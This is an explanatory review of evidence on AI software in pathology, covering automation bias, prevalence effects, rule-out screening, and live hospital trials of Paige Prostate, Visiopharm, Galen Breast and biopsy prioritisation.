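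There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but those made under the countdown were larger. They ended an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. People also generally moved closer to the AI estimate when they had less time. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from a full worklist, and a countdown may not have the same effect.

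*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI estimate influenced people's final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. More experienced people relied on the AI estimate less. Percentage estimates are unusually easy to sway because a person can move part of the way towards the software's number, which isn't possible when a pathologist has to decide whether a slide shows cancer.

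Software can also do harm by agreeing with a pathologist's mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI estimate when it was close to their own mistaken one, and that agreement generally made them more confident. In a second read, a pathologist who has overlooked a small adenoma has even less reason to look again if the software then labels the slide normal. The reviews of IGUANA's errors showed that software tends to miss small abnormalities.

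### A false "normal" on a chest X-ray

The largest effect comes from radiology. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had invented the results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong.

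Four of the 12 were cancers labelled "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these when unaided, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the false label, depending on how it was presented. Eight healthy patients had a false "abnormal" label, which raised unnecessary requests for a follow-up scan from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

The analysis covered five radiologists, so each miss rate is based on only 20 readings. A rate of 33% means six or seven misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%, still well above 2.7%.

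AI results probably influence pathologists in the same way, as the larynx study suggests, but the effect may be larger or smaller. The radiologists had one image per patient and no history, an experimenter read each AI result aloud, and no patient's care depended on their answers. A pathologist can order another stain or check the patient's other biopsies. But a slide holds far more detail than a chest X-ray, and nobody examines all of it at high magnification, so a "normal" label could more easily lead a pathologist to stop searching early.

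When readers see the AI output probably matters too. Bernstein's radiologists saw the label before deciding. In the prostate study by Raciti and colleagues, the software wrongly labelled five slides benign, and all 16 pathologists saw that output after giving their own answer. In those 80 readings, no pathologist switched from "cancer" to "no cancer", although some switched to a deferral. This is a small test, and four of the five slides were only suspicious for cancer, but it suggests that committing to a diagnosis first gives some protection against wrong AI output.

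### Why readers miss rare diseases

How often readers see disease also affects their judgement. This effect is well known from experiments in which volunteers search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained a target, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

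Medical experts also miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Cytologists, who examine cervical smears, did so when they judged photographs of cells in Boston and South Wales. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested breast radiologists at work by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening list over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one sitting.

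| Readers | Missed when disease was rare | Missed when half the images showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 30% (1% of images abnormal) | 7% |
| Cytologists in Boston | 30% (2% or 5% abnormal) | 17% |
| Cytologists in South Wales | 42% (2% or 5% abnormal) | 27% |
| Breast radiologists | 30% (about 1% abnormal) | 12% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work. All six radiologists in the later session found seven of those 15, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

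The usual explanation is that the reader's criterion changes, meaning the amount of evidence the reader wants before calling something abnormal. Suppose a group of odd-looking cells is ten times as common in diseased tissue as in healthy tissue. If the odds of disease were 1 to 100 before the reader saw the cells, they become 1 to 10, and "normal" is still the better guess. If the odds were even, they become 10 to 1 in favour of disease. A sensible reader can therefore give different answers about the same cells in two clinics where disease is not equally common.

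A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and a looser one does the opposite. Neither makes the reader better at telling disease from normal tissue. Readers also tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which adds to the misses.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found more false alarms in the session where half of the mammograms showed cancer (27% against 20%), as this explanation predicts, but the difference could have been due to chance. The radiologists also knew that this session was an experiment, so the change in prevalence may not explain all of the difference in misses.

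### What happens when software removes normal slides

Rule-out screening makes disease more common among the slides that pathologists read, so they should miss less of it and raise more false alarms. But it changes the case mix much less than these experiments did. In the earlier worked example, the share of abnormal slides rose from 42% to 61% in one clinic and from 5% to 10% in the other, so the odds that a slide was abnormal roughly doubled in both. In the mammogram experiment, the odds rose about a hundredfold.

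The volunteers' misses fell from 16% to 7% when the odds rose ninefold. If each doubling of the odds reduced misses by the same number of percentage points, one doubling would, as a rough estimate, lower them from 16% to about 13%. More specific software would have a larger effect. Paige Prostate, at the accuracy Raciti and colleagues measured, would multiply the odds by about 19.

A small improvement in pathologists' reading could offset the abnormal slides that the software leaves unread. In the clinic where 42% of slides are abnormal, the software leaves 4 abnormal slides per 1,000 unread, and pathologists read the other 416. If their miss rate fell by one percentage point, they would find about 4 more, and the total missed would be about the same as before. However, different patients would be affected, and the diseases missed could be more or less serious.

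Pathologists in that clinic would read 267 normal slides instead of 580, so their false alarm rate could double without increasing the number of false alarms. But the 267 are the normal slides that the software flagged as suspicious. Many probably look odd to a pathologist too, so the rate would be higher than usual even if pathologists kept the same criterion.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which used 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. When radiologists first read the mammograms in ordinary screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. When radiologists reread them in the study, without AI, sensitivity rose to 81% and specificity fell to 67%.

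Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the shift to the high share of cancers and warn that AI triage could have the same effect. Other differences probably contributed. The study radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison and did not know the women's symptoms or biopsy history, which would make harmless changes look more suspicious. They also knew that no one would be recalled because of their answers. The drop in specificity would therefore likely be smaller in a hospital.

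When the same radiologists reread the images with AI output, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. Both moved towards the software's figures of 69% and 96%, which reflected a threshold set for ordinary screening. The radiologists mostly used the output to dismiss their suspicions. They changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative, 57 of them wrongly, and only 6 from negative to positive. A laboratory that filters its worklist and also displays the AI output could therefore lose some of the sensitivity gained by filtering.

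Adding abnormal images to a list is another way to make disease seem more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of breast screening, the added images led people to find more tumours, but in one experiment false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%. The readers became more willing to call an image abnormal without getting better at recognising cancer.

None of these experiments used a software-filtered worklist, and no published study appears to have asked pathologists to read the same slides in both a full worklist and a filtered one. Researchers usually calculate the effect instead. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* removed low-scoring mammograms from an existing set of readings and assumed that the radiologists would have read the rest the same way. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) also uses readings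 that radiologists made without filtering. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of AI for brain scans, lists the long-term effect of putting flagged scans first as unknown.

Trials in live breast screening suggest that overcalling isn't inevitable. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, described in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the false-positive rate was 1.5% both with and without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined six studies and found no consistent change in the number of women recalled. Recalls fell by about a fifth in two programmes and rose by 13% in another. The review concludes that the result depends on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements. Breast screening programmes watch their recall rates closely,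 which may keep radiologists' judgement from drifting, but a pathology laboratory may have no comparable figure.

### Choosing what to display

In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the falsely cleared cancers when the supposed AI gave only labels, and 20.7% when it also drew boxes around suspicious areas on other images. The boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled "abnormal", so they could not have pointed to the missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the flagged images and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

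The radiologists also ordered unnecessary scans for more of the falsely flagged patients when they believed the AI result would go into the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5%). They may have felt it was risky to disagree with the software on the record. This is awkward for laboratories, which need a record of the output to audit the software.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) explains that marks on an image draw the eye even when people have been told to ignore them, and that readers miss more cancers outside the marked area. A plain label does not have this drawback. Something similar may have happened once in the prostate study, when Paige Prostate correctly flagged a cancer but marked the wrong spot, and a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to "no cancer". Neither the prostate study nor the larynx study compared its display with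 a plain label, so neither can show whether a heat map makes pathologists more or less accurate.

Patterson and Kunar tested text messages beside the image instead. About 150 non-expert volunteers looked for simulated cancers, which were present in 10% of mammograms. Some saw a message on every image, and others saw one only when the software suspected cancer. The wording was either definite ("Cancer Present") or cautious ("Cancer Likely"). The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the wording was definite and messages appeared only for suspected cancers.

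Readers still relied too much on the software, probably because the lack of an alert hinted that the image was normal. The software in the experiment missed 10 of the 30 cancers, so that hint was often misleading.

Under the COBIx plan described earlier, a missing alert would instead mean that the software had hidden a low-confidence result, which should encourage the pathologist to look more closely. The larynx study supports hiding such results, since all six slides on which pathologists and software missed the same cancer had low confidence scores. Pathologists could still ask to see the hidden output, so an experiment would need to measure how often they do so and whether they then follow it.

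## Hospitals where pathologists read every slide with AI

In a working hospital, unlike in those experiments, patients' treatment depends on the pathologist's answers, and the pathologist can order a stain, ask a colleague or come back to the slide the next day. Four studies have followed pathologists using AI on live cases in Britain and the Netherlands. A pathologist still read every case, so none of the studies tests rule-out screening directly, but they show how often the software failed to flag disease in new patients and what pathologists did with its output.

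### Articulate Pro

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account. The study, Articulate Pro, followed hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol for about two years from June 2022 as they introduced Paige Prostate. It covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with AI. All 11 pathologists were specialists in urological pathology. The hospitals appear in the results only as sites A, B and C.

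Paige Prostate marks the most suspicious spot on a slide with a crosshair and proposes a grade if it finds cancer. Grades range from Grade Group 1 to 5. Group 1 cancers grow slowly enough that doctors often recommend active surveillance, or regular monitoring instead of treatment.

Pathologists first reported 564 cases without AI as a baseline. After a short pilot, they used the software as a second read, and finally as a concurrent read on 604 cases. In the second-read phase, the pathologist finished the case, including any extra stains or colleagues' opinions, and locked the diagnosis into a database before opening the AI output. If the pathologist and the AI disagreed about whether the patient had cancer, or about the highest grade, the pathologist had to order a stain or consult a colleague before signing the report. Browning and colleagues made an exception for disagreements between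 Grade Groups 4 and 5, which seldom affect treatment.

### What the second read changed

Sites A and B completed the second-read phase, with 386 cases. The final report differed from the locked diagnosis in 21 of them (5.4%). Nineteen were changes of grade. In the other two, the locked diagnosis was benign, and the final report was Grade Group 1 cancer in one and atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) in the other. ASAP means that a few glands look suspicious, but not enough to diagnose cancer.

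Panels of pathologists and cancer clinicians at the two hospitals judged that 5 of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care. One man gained active surveillance as an option but chose treatment. Another was no longer a candidate for surveillance and had his prostate removed. For a third, the higher grade made doctors more likely to recommend treatment than waiting. The other two were the cases first read as benign.

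In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade differed from the software's. Twice, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3, the software proposed 4, and the colleague who reviewed the case chose 2. In another case, the pathologist's and the software's grades were both 4, but the final grade was 3.

In these cases the software mainly prompted a second opinion, and second opinions change grades even without AI. When the study's pathologists graded a shared set of cases beforehand, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Articulate Pro had no comparison group in which colleagues reviewed as many cases without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 21 changes required the software.

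The protocol required an extra review, either a stain or another opinion, in 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose to seek one in 16 more. These 158 reviews (41% of cases) changed 21 reports. About one review in 32 led to a change that could have affected care.

### The stain that a pathologist held back

In one of the five important changes, the pathologist had noticed the tiny group of glands that turned out to be cancer, thought they were probably benign, and considered ordering IHC to make sure. The pathologist locked the diagnosis as "benign" because the AI output was coming next and was expected to flag the same spot, confirming that a stain was worthwhile. The software did flag it, the pathologist ordered the stain, and the patient went on to active surveillance.

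The study counts this as a change caused by AI assistance, but Browning and colleagues say that the pathologist would have requested the stain anyway without AI. The software therefore contributed little to finding this cancer. If it had missed the spot, the protocol would have required no further check, and the pathologist would have had to remember the doubt and act on it.

The pathologist locked in a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, as a second read requires, but knowing that the output was coming changed that diagnosis. Browning and colleagues suspect that others instead read more carefully in this phase to avoid errors the software would catch. In either case, the locked diagnosis differs slightly from what the pathologist would have reported without AI, so comparing diagnoses before and after the output is shown can overstate or understate the benefit.

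### When the software flagged nothing

Articulate Pro shows what pathologists found in the cases that would qualify for an AI-only report, those in which the software flagged no slide.

| Phase and site | Cases with no flag | Final diagnosis ASAP | Final diagnosis cancer | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, site A | 30 | 7 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Second read, site B | 24 | 2 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Concurrent read, site A | 62 | 2 | 0 | 96.8% |
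| Concurrent read, site B | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Concurrent read, site C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 86.7% |

In the second-read phase, 11 of the 54 unflagged cases (about 1 in 5) were not benign. This figure is hard to interpret, but taken at face value, it rules out leaving such cases unread.

The software's 11 misses included 9 of the 28 ASAP cases in this phase but only 2 of the 293 cancers. Its developers trained it to find cancer and did not teach it ASAP as a separate category. Pathologists have no clear criteria for ASAP, and its share of cases varied from 2.9% to 9.2% between sites and phases. If only missed cancers counted as misses, the NPV would be 96%.

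Ignoring missed ASAP altogether would make the software look too good, though. A man with this diagnosis has regular blood tests, and his doctors will repeat the biopsy sooner if the results rise. The hospital panels counted the change from benign to ASAP among the five that could have affected care. Missing ASAP must therefore count against the software if finding it counts as a benefit.

Disease was also very common (83% of the 386 men had cancer or ASAP), which lowers the NPV. Even if the software had cleared every benign case, 11 misses would have limited the NPV to 86%. In the archive study by da Silva and colleagues, where the program missed no patient, half of the men had cancer. At that prevalence, the error rates from Articulate Pro's second-read phase would give an NPV of about 95%.

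The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 90% for site A and 63% to 95% for site B.

The higher values in the concurrent phase come from a weaker test, because Browning and colleagues judged the software against the final report, which the pathologist wrote with the output available. A pathologist who saw no flag might have decided that a few odd glands were benign after all, and the software would then have been counted as correct. At site A, the share of ASAP cases did fall from 9.2% in the second-read phase to 3.9% in the concurrent phase, though at site C it was higher in the concurrent phase than at baseline. Neither phase could reveal a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed.

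Whatever the true NPV, AI-only reports on unflagged cases would have removed few cases from the pathologists' workload, and probably an even smaller share of their reading time. The software left 14% of cases unflagged in the second-read phase and 20% in the concurrent phase. These hospitals see many men whose scans already suggest cancer, so AI-only reports would save more work at a service with more benign biopsies.

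### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study. They found the software most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing, and ranked this ahead of supporting a cancer diagnosis. All eight were confident that most unflagged cases would prove benign and agreed that the software didn't generally miss suspicious areas.

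The first belief is correct, since 157 of the 174 unflagged cases across the two phases were benign. But a pathologist who finds a clean result helpful can still catch the other 17. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue, because too much trust in a clean result could lead them to miss cancer or ASAP. The larynx experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues shows the risk is real, particularly for less experienced readers.

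Requests for IHC had fallen sharply at all three hospitals, but only one of the eight pathologists thought that the software might reduce them, and six were neutral.

### Fewer stains, and faster reports at one site

Browning and colleagues compared the concurrent phase with the baseline phase. Turnaround here means the time from the biopsy's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report.

| Site | Cases with IHC, before and with AI | Average turnaround, before and with AI | Change after adjusting for diagnosis |
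|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9%, then 24.1% | 163 hours, then 131 | 30 hours faster |
| B | 25.7%, then 14.0% | 134 hours, then 140 | 6 hours slower (could be chance) |
| C | 40.0%, then 20.7% | 303 hours, then 274 | 29 hours faster (could be chance) |

The fall in IHC is the study's most consistent result, and it held at each site after the researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, other things may have changed between the phases. At site C, only two of the four pathologists in the concurrent phase had also taken part in the baseline phase. Nobody later stained the cases that had gone without IHC, so the study can't show directly that the omitted stains were unnecessary. It is somewhat reassuring that the share of cases with a cancer diagnosis did not fall at any site.

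The held-back stain suggests one way the software could have reduced requests. A pathologist with a slight doubt sees no flag and decides not to order the stain. This works well if the software reliably finds the cancers that cause such doubts. But ASAP cases are far more likely than others to need IHC, and the software missed about a third of them in the second-read phase. A clean result is therefore least dependable in the cases where a pathologist would most want to use it instead of a stain.

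Turnaround time includes waiting as well as reading. At site A, about 25 of the 30 hours saved came after the case had reached the pathologist, and a case that needs no extra stain avoids that wait. Site A also had the best-integrated system, with the AI output opening directly from the laboratory's software. At site B, a second pathologist routinely re-reports every case before the weekly treatment meeting, so turnaround depends on the meeting schedule and faster reading makes little difference.

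The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* reports quicker turnaround "in some centres", but only site A's result was statistically clear. Browning and colleagues estimate that saving a day per biopsy across the UK could spare patients 100,000 days of waiting, which assumes that every laboratory would do as well as site A. They may be right that general pathologists, who read most of the country's prostate biopsies, would gain more in accuracy than specialists did, but Articulate Pro included no general pathologists. A 2026 review, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, is more cautious about prostate pathology software as a whole, finding stronger evidence for evaluating it under supervision than for assuming it will be useful everywhere.

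Paige helped design the study and write the paper, and two of the paper's authors worked for the company, but Paige took no part in analysing the data.

### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

The Dutch trials had a feature that Articulate Pro lacked, an extra stain on every slide that the pathologist called negative.

Breast cancer that spreads to the lymph nodes usually reaches the sentinel nodes first, the ones that drain the tumour directly. Surgeons remove them so that pathologists can look for deposits of cancer. About two thirds of patients have none, and the deposits that do occur can be tiny. Pathologists call deposits of at least 2 millimetres macrometastases, smaller ones down to 0.2 millimetres micrometastases, and anything below that isolated tumour cells. At University Medical Center Utrecht, pathologists read five H&E slides from each block of tissue. If they find no cancer, the laboratory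 adds immunohistochemistry (IHC).

Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, report a trial there called CONFIDENT-B. It covered 190 sentinel node specimens from 182 patients, with 100 specimens in the AI group and 90 in the control group. The pathologists switched between working with and without AI every two weeks, because they thought switching from case to case would be unmanageable. Visiopharm's software outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least suspicious, and pathologists saw the outlines while reading the slides (a concurrent read).

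By chance, the AI fortnights brought fewer and smaller metastases, with 25 in the AI group (4 of them macrometastases) and 34 in the control group (13 of them macrometastases). Small metastases are harder to see, which complicates the main result, how often pathologists needed IHC to find a metastasis. They needed it at nearly the same rate in both groups, for 10 of the 25 metastases with AI (40%) and 15 of the 34 without (44%). After adjusting for metastasis size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimated that the risk of needing IHC was 32% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 65% lower). The adjustment is reasonable, but with only 59 metastases the result depends a good deal on the statistical model.

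The trial reduced total staining only slightly. Every specimen that looked clear still had IHC, and the AI group had more of these specimens. The published counts imply that about 85% of specimens in the AI group needed IHC, against 79% in the control group. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI cut the staining bill by about €3,000, from about €36,000.

Reading times fell more impressively, from 6 minutes 4 seconds per specimen to 3 minutes 41 seconds, even though the timed specimens in the AI group had more slides. The time per slide fell from about 49 seconds to 19. However, the figures come from only 27 readings, 23 of them by one pathologist, and a researcher timed them with a stopwatch while sitting next to the pathologist. The pathologists also knew that IHC would follow if they found nothing. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues accept that pathologists might look harder, and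 take longer, without IHC to follow.

### An outline that the pathologist overlooked

With AI, pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases on the H&E slides, and without it they found 7 of 14. One of the two they missed with AI was in tissue burnt by the surgeon's cautery, and the software missed it too. The software had outlined the other, partly in yellow and partly in orange, but the pathologist called the node clear before IHC revealed the cancer.

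Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist never checked the outline, because low-suspicion outlines rarely contain cancer. On average, each slide had 7.1 yellow outlines, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red. A typical specimen has nine slides, so a pathologist would have to check more than 60 yellow outlines, nearly all around blood vessels, nerves and other harmless structures. Moving from one outline to the next in the viewer was slow. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want pathologists to review every outline, including the yellow ones, and propose a gallery that would show them side by side.

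This case shows that the software's sensitivity can overstate how many cancers pathologists find with it. The software outlined 23 of the 24 micrometastases in the trial, but an outline helps the patient only if a pathologist looks at it and recognises the cancer.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also suggest skipping IHC when a pathologist working with AI finds nothing, unless the patient had drug treatment before surgery. Isolated tumour cells affect treatment only in those patients. Skipping IHC for the others would save an estimated €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the laboratory keeps IHC for every negative case.

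Under this proposal a pathologist still reads every slide, but nobody checks a negative answer. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues support it mainly with the software's record, and they don't count the burnt micrometastasis against the software because no tumour was visible on that slide. They acknowledge that 24 micrometastases are too few to exclude occasional misses, and that even the full set of H&E and IHC sections samples only about a tenth of each block. But the proposal depends on how well the pathologist and the software do together, and they missed 2 of 10, both in patients who would have received a negative report without IHC.

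### Prostate biopsies in Utrecht

*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial, CONFIDENT-P, on 237 prostate slides from 82 patients. The trial again alternated between the control and AI groups every two weeks. In the control group, pathologists had H&E and IHC for every slide. In the AI group, they read the H&E slide with Paige Prostate and requested IHC only if they needed it or found no cancer.

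With AI, the use of IHC per detected cancer fell by 45% when counted by patient and by 59% when counted by slide. The saving was 34 stains, or €1,700 at €50 per stain. Much of the reduction could come from the change in routine, because pathologists who read the H&E slide first would recognise many cancers without IHC, with or without AI. The trial had no group that read H&E first without AI, so it can't separate the two effects.

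Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per H&E slide with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported being confident or highly confident in 80% of diagnoses with AI and 56% without. In *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, an earlier summary of the trial plan, Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues list Paige as a source of research funding.

### Software that orders the stains

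In the NHS trial of Ibex's Galen Breast, the software could order stains before any pathologist had opened the case. The trial, called DEBORAH, began in July 2024 at five centres in England and Wales, and the software processed 9,143 breast biopsies. In *Scanning whole slide images with the Ibex Galen AI breast algorithm*, Bailey (2026) describes the trial from Peterborough, where he leads the histopathology department.

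For the first three months, Galen provided a second read. Peterborough had previously double-reported all breast biopsies, but in this phase a second person looked at a case only if the pathologist and the software disagreed. The next nine months used a form of triage, in which Galen analysed the H&E slide first and ordered stains according to a fixed scheme. The pathologist then received the H&E slide and the stains together and could usually finish the case in one sitting.

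Bailey reports that Galen detected cancer with 100% sensitivity, 99.6% specificity and an NPV of 100%. Its sensitivity for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, was 96.8%. Both figures can be correct because software that mistakes one type of cancer for another still recognises the biopsy as malignant. These results are much better than Articulate Pro's, but Bailey gives neither the number of cancers nor confidence intervals. He also doesn't explain how the analysis treated borderline diagnoses, which caused most of the misses in the prostate study.

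Peterborough contributed 1,429 biopsies. Staining of benign biopsies fell by 79%, but total staining fell by only 11%, presumably because cancers need receptor tests whatever the software finds. Costs fell by about £12,000. Turnaround stayed at six days while the workload grew by 16%. The Health Research Authority's *Deployment of an AI solution for supporting breast cancer diagnosis*, the official record of the trial, lists shorter turnaround as the first aim and Ibex as the sponsor. It is unknown whether the other four centres did better, because the trial's full results were still unpublished when Bailey wrote in April 2026.

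During the trial, a quarter of biopsies required more stains after the software's first order, so the pathologist had to wait for them and return to the case. Bailey and Ibex later revised the ordering scheme and reduced that share to below 5%. Peterborough then introduced a similar scheme for prostate biopsies, which cut staining by 75% and saves more than £50,000 a year. Peterborough had previously stained every prostate case, as Utrecht did in its control group, so it could save more than the Articulate Pro hospitals, which stained 26% to 40% of cases before they had AI.

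Ordering stains in advance also lets pathologists infer the software's result before they look at the tissue, even with the heat maps switched off. The software probably detected cancer in a breast biopsy that arrives with receptor stains, and probably found nothing in one that arrives without stains. No study seems to have tested whether this hint makes pathologists search less carefully.

### Second or concurrent read in practice

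In Articulate Pro, a second read by AI could not save stains because pathologists had ordered them before they saw the AI's output. A second read also adds a step to every case and, under that study's rules, a further review to about two in five. It can save labour where it replaces a second human reader, as it did in Peterborough, but most laboratories don't double-report routine biopsies. All the savings in Articulate Pro and the Utrecht trials came from concurrent reads.

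Site C reported 11 cases in the second-read phase and then moved to the concurrent read, because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long. Some of that work came from the research, so a hospital using a second read routinely would have fewer forms to fill in. It would still have to decide what to do whenever the software and the pathologist disagreed on a grade, which happened in more than a third of the cancers at site A and about half at site B.

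The concurrent read was easier to work with, and at least two of the three hospitals have adopted AI assistance for the long term. Despite its name, it let pathologists choose when to see the AI output. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) explain in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* that pathologists in Articulate Pro opened the output by clicking an "AI button". One pathologist could click it before looking at the tissue, while another could wait until the end, in effect doing a second read without the paperwork. The published results combine these cases, so they can't show whether the order made a difference.

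Some laboratories may not have this choice. Jia, Verrill and colleagues note that Paige's cancer detection program is approved only as a second read in the United States, while in the UK and Europe it is approved for both. They also warn that approval mainly gives confidence in how a company developed its software, and that the way a hospital fits the software into its work can create new hazards.

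A laboratory that uses only concurrent reads cannot count how often the software changes a pathologist's report. The second-read phase could count 21 changed reports because each pathologist had recorded an opinion first. The concurrent phase had no such record, so if a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the software, the final report would show only agreement. Browning and colleagues suggest using a period of second reads to train pathologists before they move to concurrent reading, and DEBORAH also began with three months of second reads. After that period, a laboratory could still ask pathologists to lock in an opinion before seeing the software's result in a small random sample of cases. This would give some warning if they began to accept the software's mistakes, and would take a fraction of the work that proved too much for site C.

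## Hospitals and simulations where AI sets the order or the route

Software can affect patients without showing the pathologist anything, by changing how soon someone reads a case, which pathologist reads it or which tests come first. Only a few laboratories have tried this on live cases, so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

### A queue of 100 cases

Suppose 100 biopsies are waiting, 10 of them cancers, and the laboratory reads 20 a day. In random order, patients with and without cancer both wait 3 days on average. If software puts the cancers first, pathologists read all 10 on day 1, along with 10 other cases. The remaining 80 fill days 2 to 5, so patients without cancer wait 3.2 days on average. The waits still add up to 300 days, and the pathologists do the same amount of work.

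A cancer that the software wrongly ranks last waits until day 5, but a pathologist still reads it. More errors are therefore acceptable in prioritisation than in rule-out screening. In *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies*, Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) trained a program on biopsies of the womb lining from Glasgow. The program classified 97% of malignant slides correctly, which they consider good enough for prioritisation. Under rule-out screening, the other 3% could go unread.

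If the laboratory clears its queue, an error only delays a case. Suppose instead that 22 cases arrive each day, the laboratory reads 20, and the software moves 4 to the front. The laboratory then has time for only 16 of the 18 low-priority cases. After 50 working days, 100 low-priority cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than six working days even if staff always take the oldest first. If staff strictly follow the software's ranking, they may never read the lowest-ranked cases. A laboratory can prevent this by setting a maximum wait, after which any case moves up.

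Prioritisation saves more time when readers are busier. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, by Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA (2024), shows this for radiology. They modelled a radiologist who takes ten minutes per image, with disease in 10% of images. The software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 triage programs cleared by the FDA. In a quiet clinic, few images are waiting to be read, so the software saves a few minutes at most. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, it saves diseased patients about 36 minutes on average.

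Patients whose disease the software misses wait longer, and the staff shortages that make prioritisation worthwhile also lengthen this added delay. If a radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the standard formulas for such a queue give a wait of 40 minutes without the software and 49 minutes for missed patients with it. At 95%, the waits are just over three hours and nearly four hours.

### Two evaluations in Taunton

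Mayall and colleagues tested prioritisation on live large bowel biopsies in Taunton. Their software analysed odd-numbered cases and moved those it labelled neoplastic (adenoma or cancer) or inflamed to the front of the queue. Even-numbered cases followed the usual route. The laboratory had no permanent backlog, so they collected data during two periods in 2022 when staff leave had created a backlog of several days. The times below run from the end of scanning to the signed report.

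| Diagnosis | Usual route | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma or cancer | 5 days 20 hours (47 cases) | 2 days 17 hours (41 cases) |
| Inflammation | 5 days 23 hours (17 cases) | 3 days 5 hours (18 cases) |
| Hyperplastic polyp or sessile serrated lesion | 5 days 0 hours (13 cases) | 4 days 7 hours (10 cases) |
| Normal | 5 days 7 hours (26 cases) | 4 days 15 hours (46 cases) |

The improvement for neoplasia is clear. The improvement for inflammation is barely statistically significant, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

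Only three of the 88 neoplastic cases were cancers, because endoscopists usually recognise bowel cancer and mark the biopsy as urgent. Nearly all the rest were adenomas, which endoscopists have often already removed, so receiving the report three days earlier probably changed little for most of these patients.

The comparison may also overstate what the laboratory would gain from using the software on every case. The same pathologists presumably read both groups, so each odd-numbered case that moved forward pushed even-numbered ones back. In the queue of 100, suppose the software handles 50 cases and moves half of them to the front, about the share of the AI group in Taunton that had neoplasia or inflammation. These 25 cases wait 1.2 days on average, while the other 75, including the whole comparison group, wait 3.6 days instead of 3. Researchers would measure a gain of 2.4 days, although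 the software had saved only 1.8. If the laboratory then used it on every case, 50 cases would move forward and wait 1.8 days, a saving of only 1.2.

Mayall and colleagues state that the method does not reduce pathologists' workload and helps only when there is a backlog. The project cost £14,800 excluding salaries, and connecting the software to the laboratory's systems took more time and money than developing it. Two members of the team are directors of an IT company that the hospital trust partly owns.

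Mayall, Mayall and Bodger (2026) repeated the design in Taunton with biopsies from the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. There were 313 cases in the usual route and 329 in the AI route. Reports of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the bowel lining, took 6 days with AI and 10 without. This is a modest gain because patients may have had the disease for years.

AI did not speed up neoplastic cases, and the software's sensitivity for adenocarcinoma was only 50%. Duodenal cancer is rare, so that figure probably comes from very few cases, perhaps one detected out of two. It is too imprecise to show how well the software detects cancer, but it gives no reason to rely on the software to do so.

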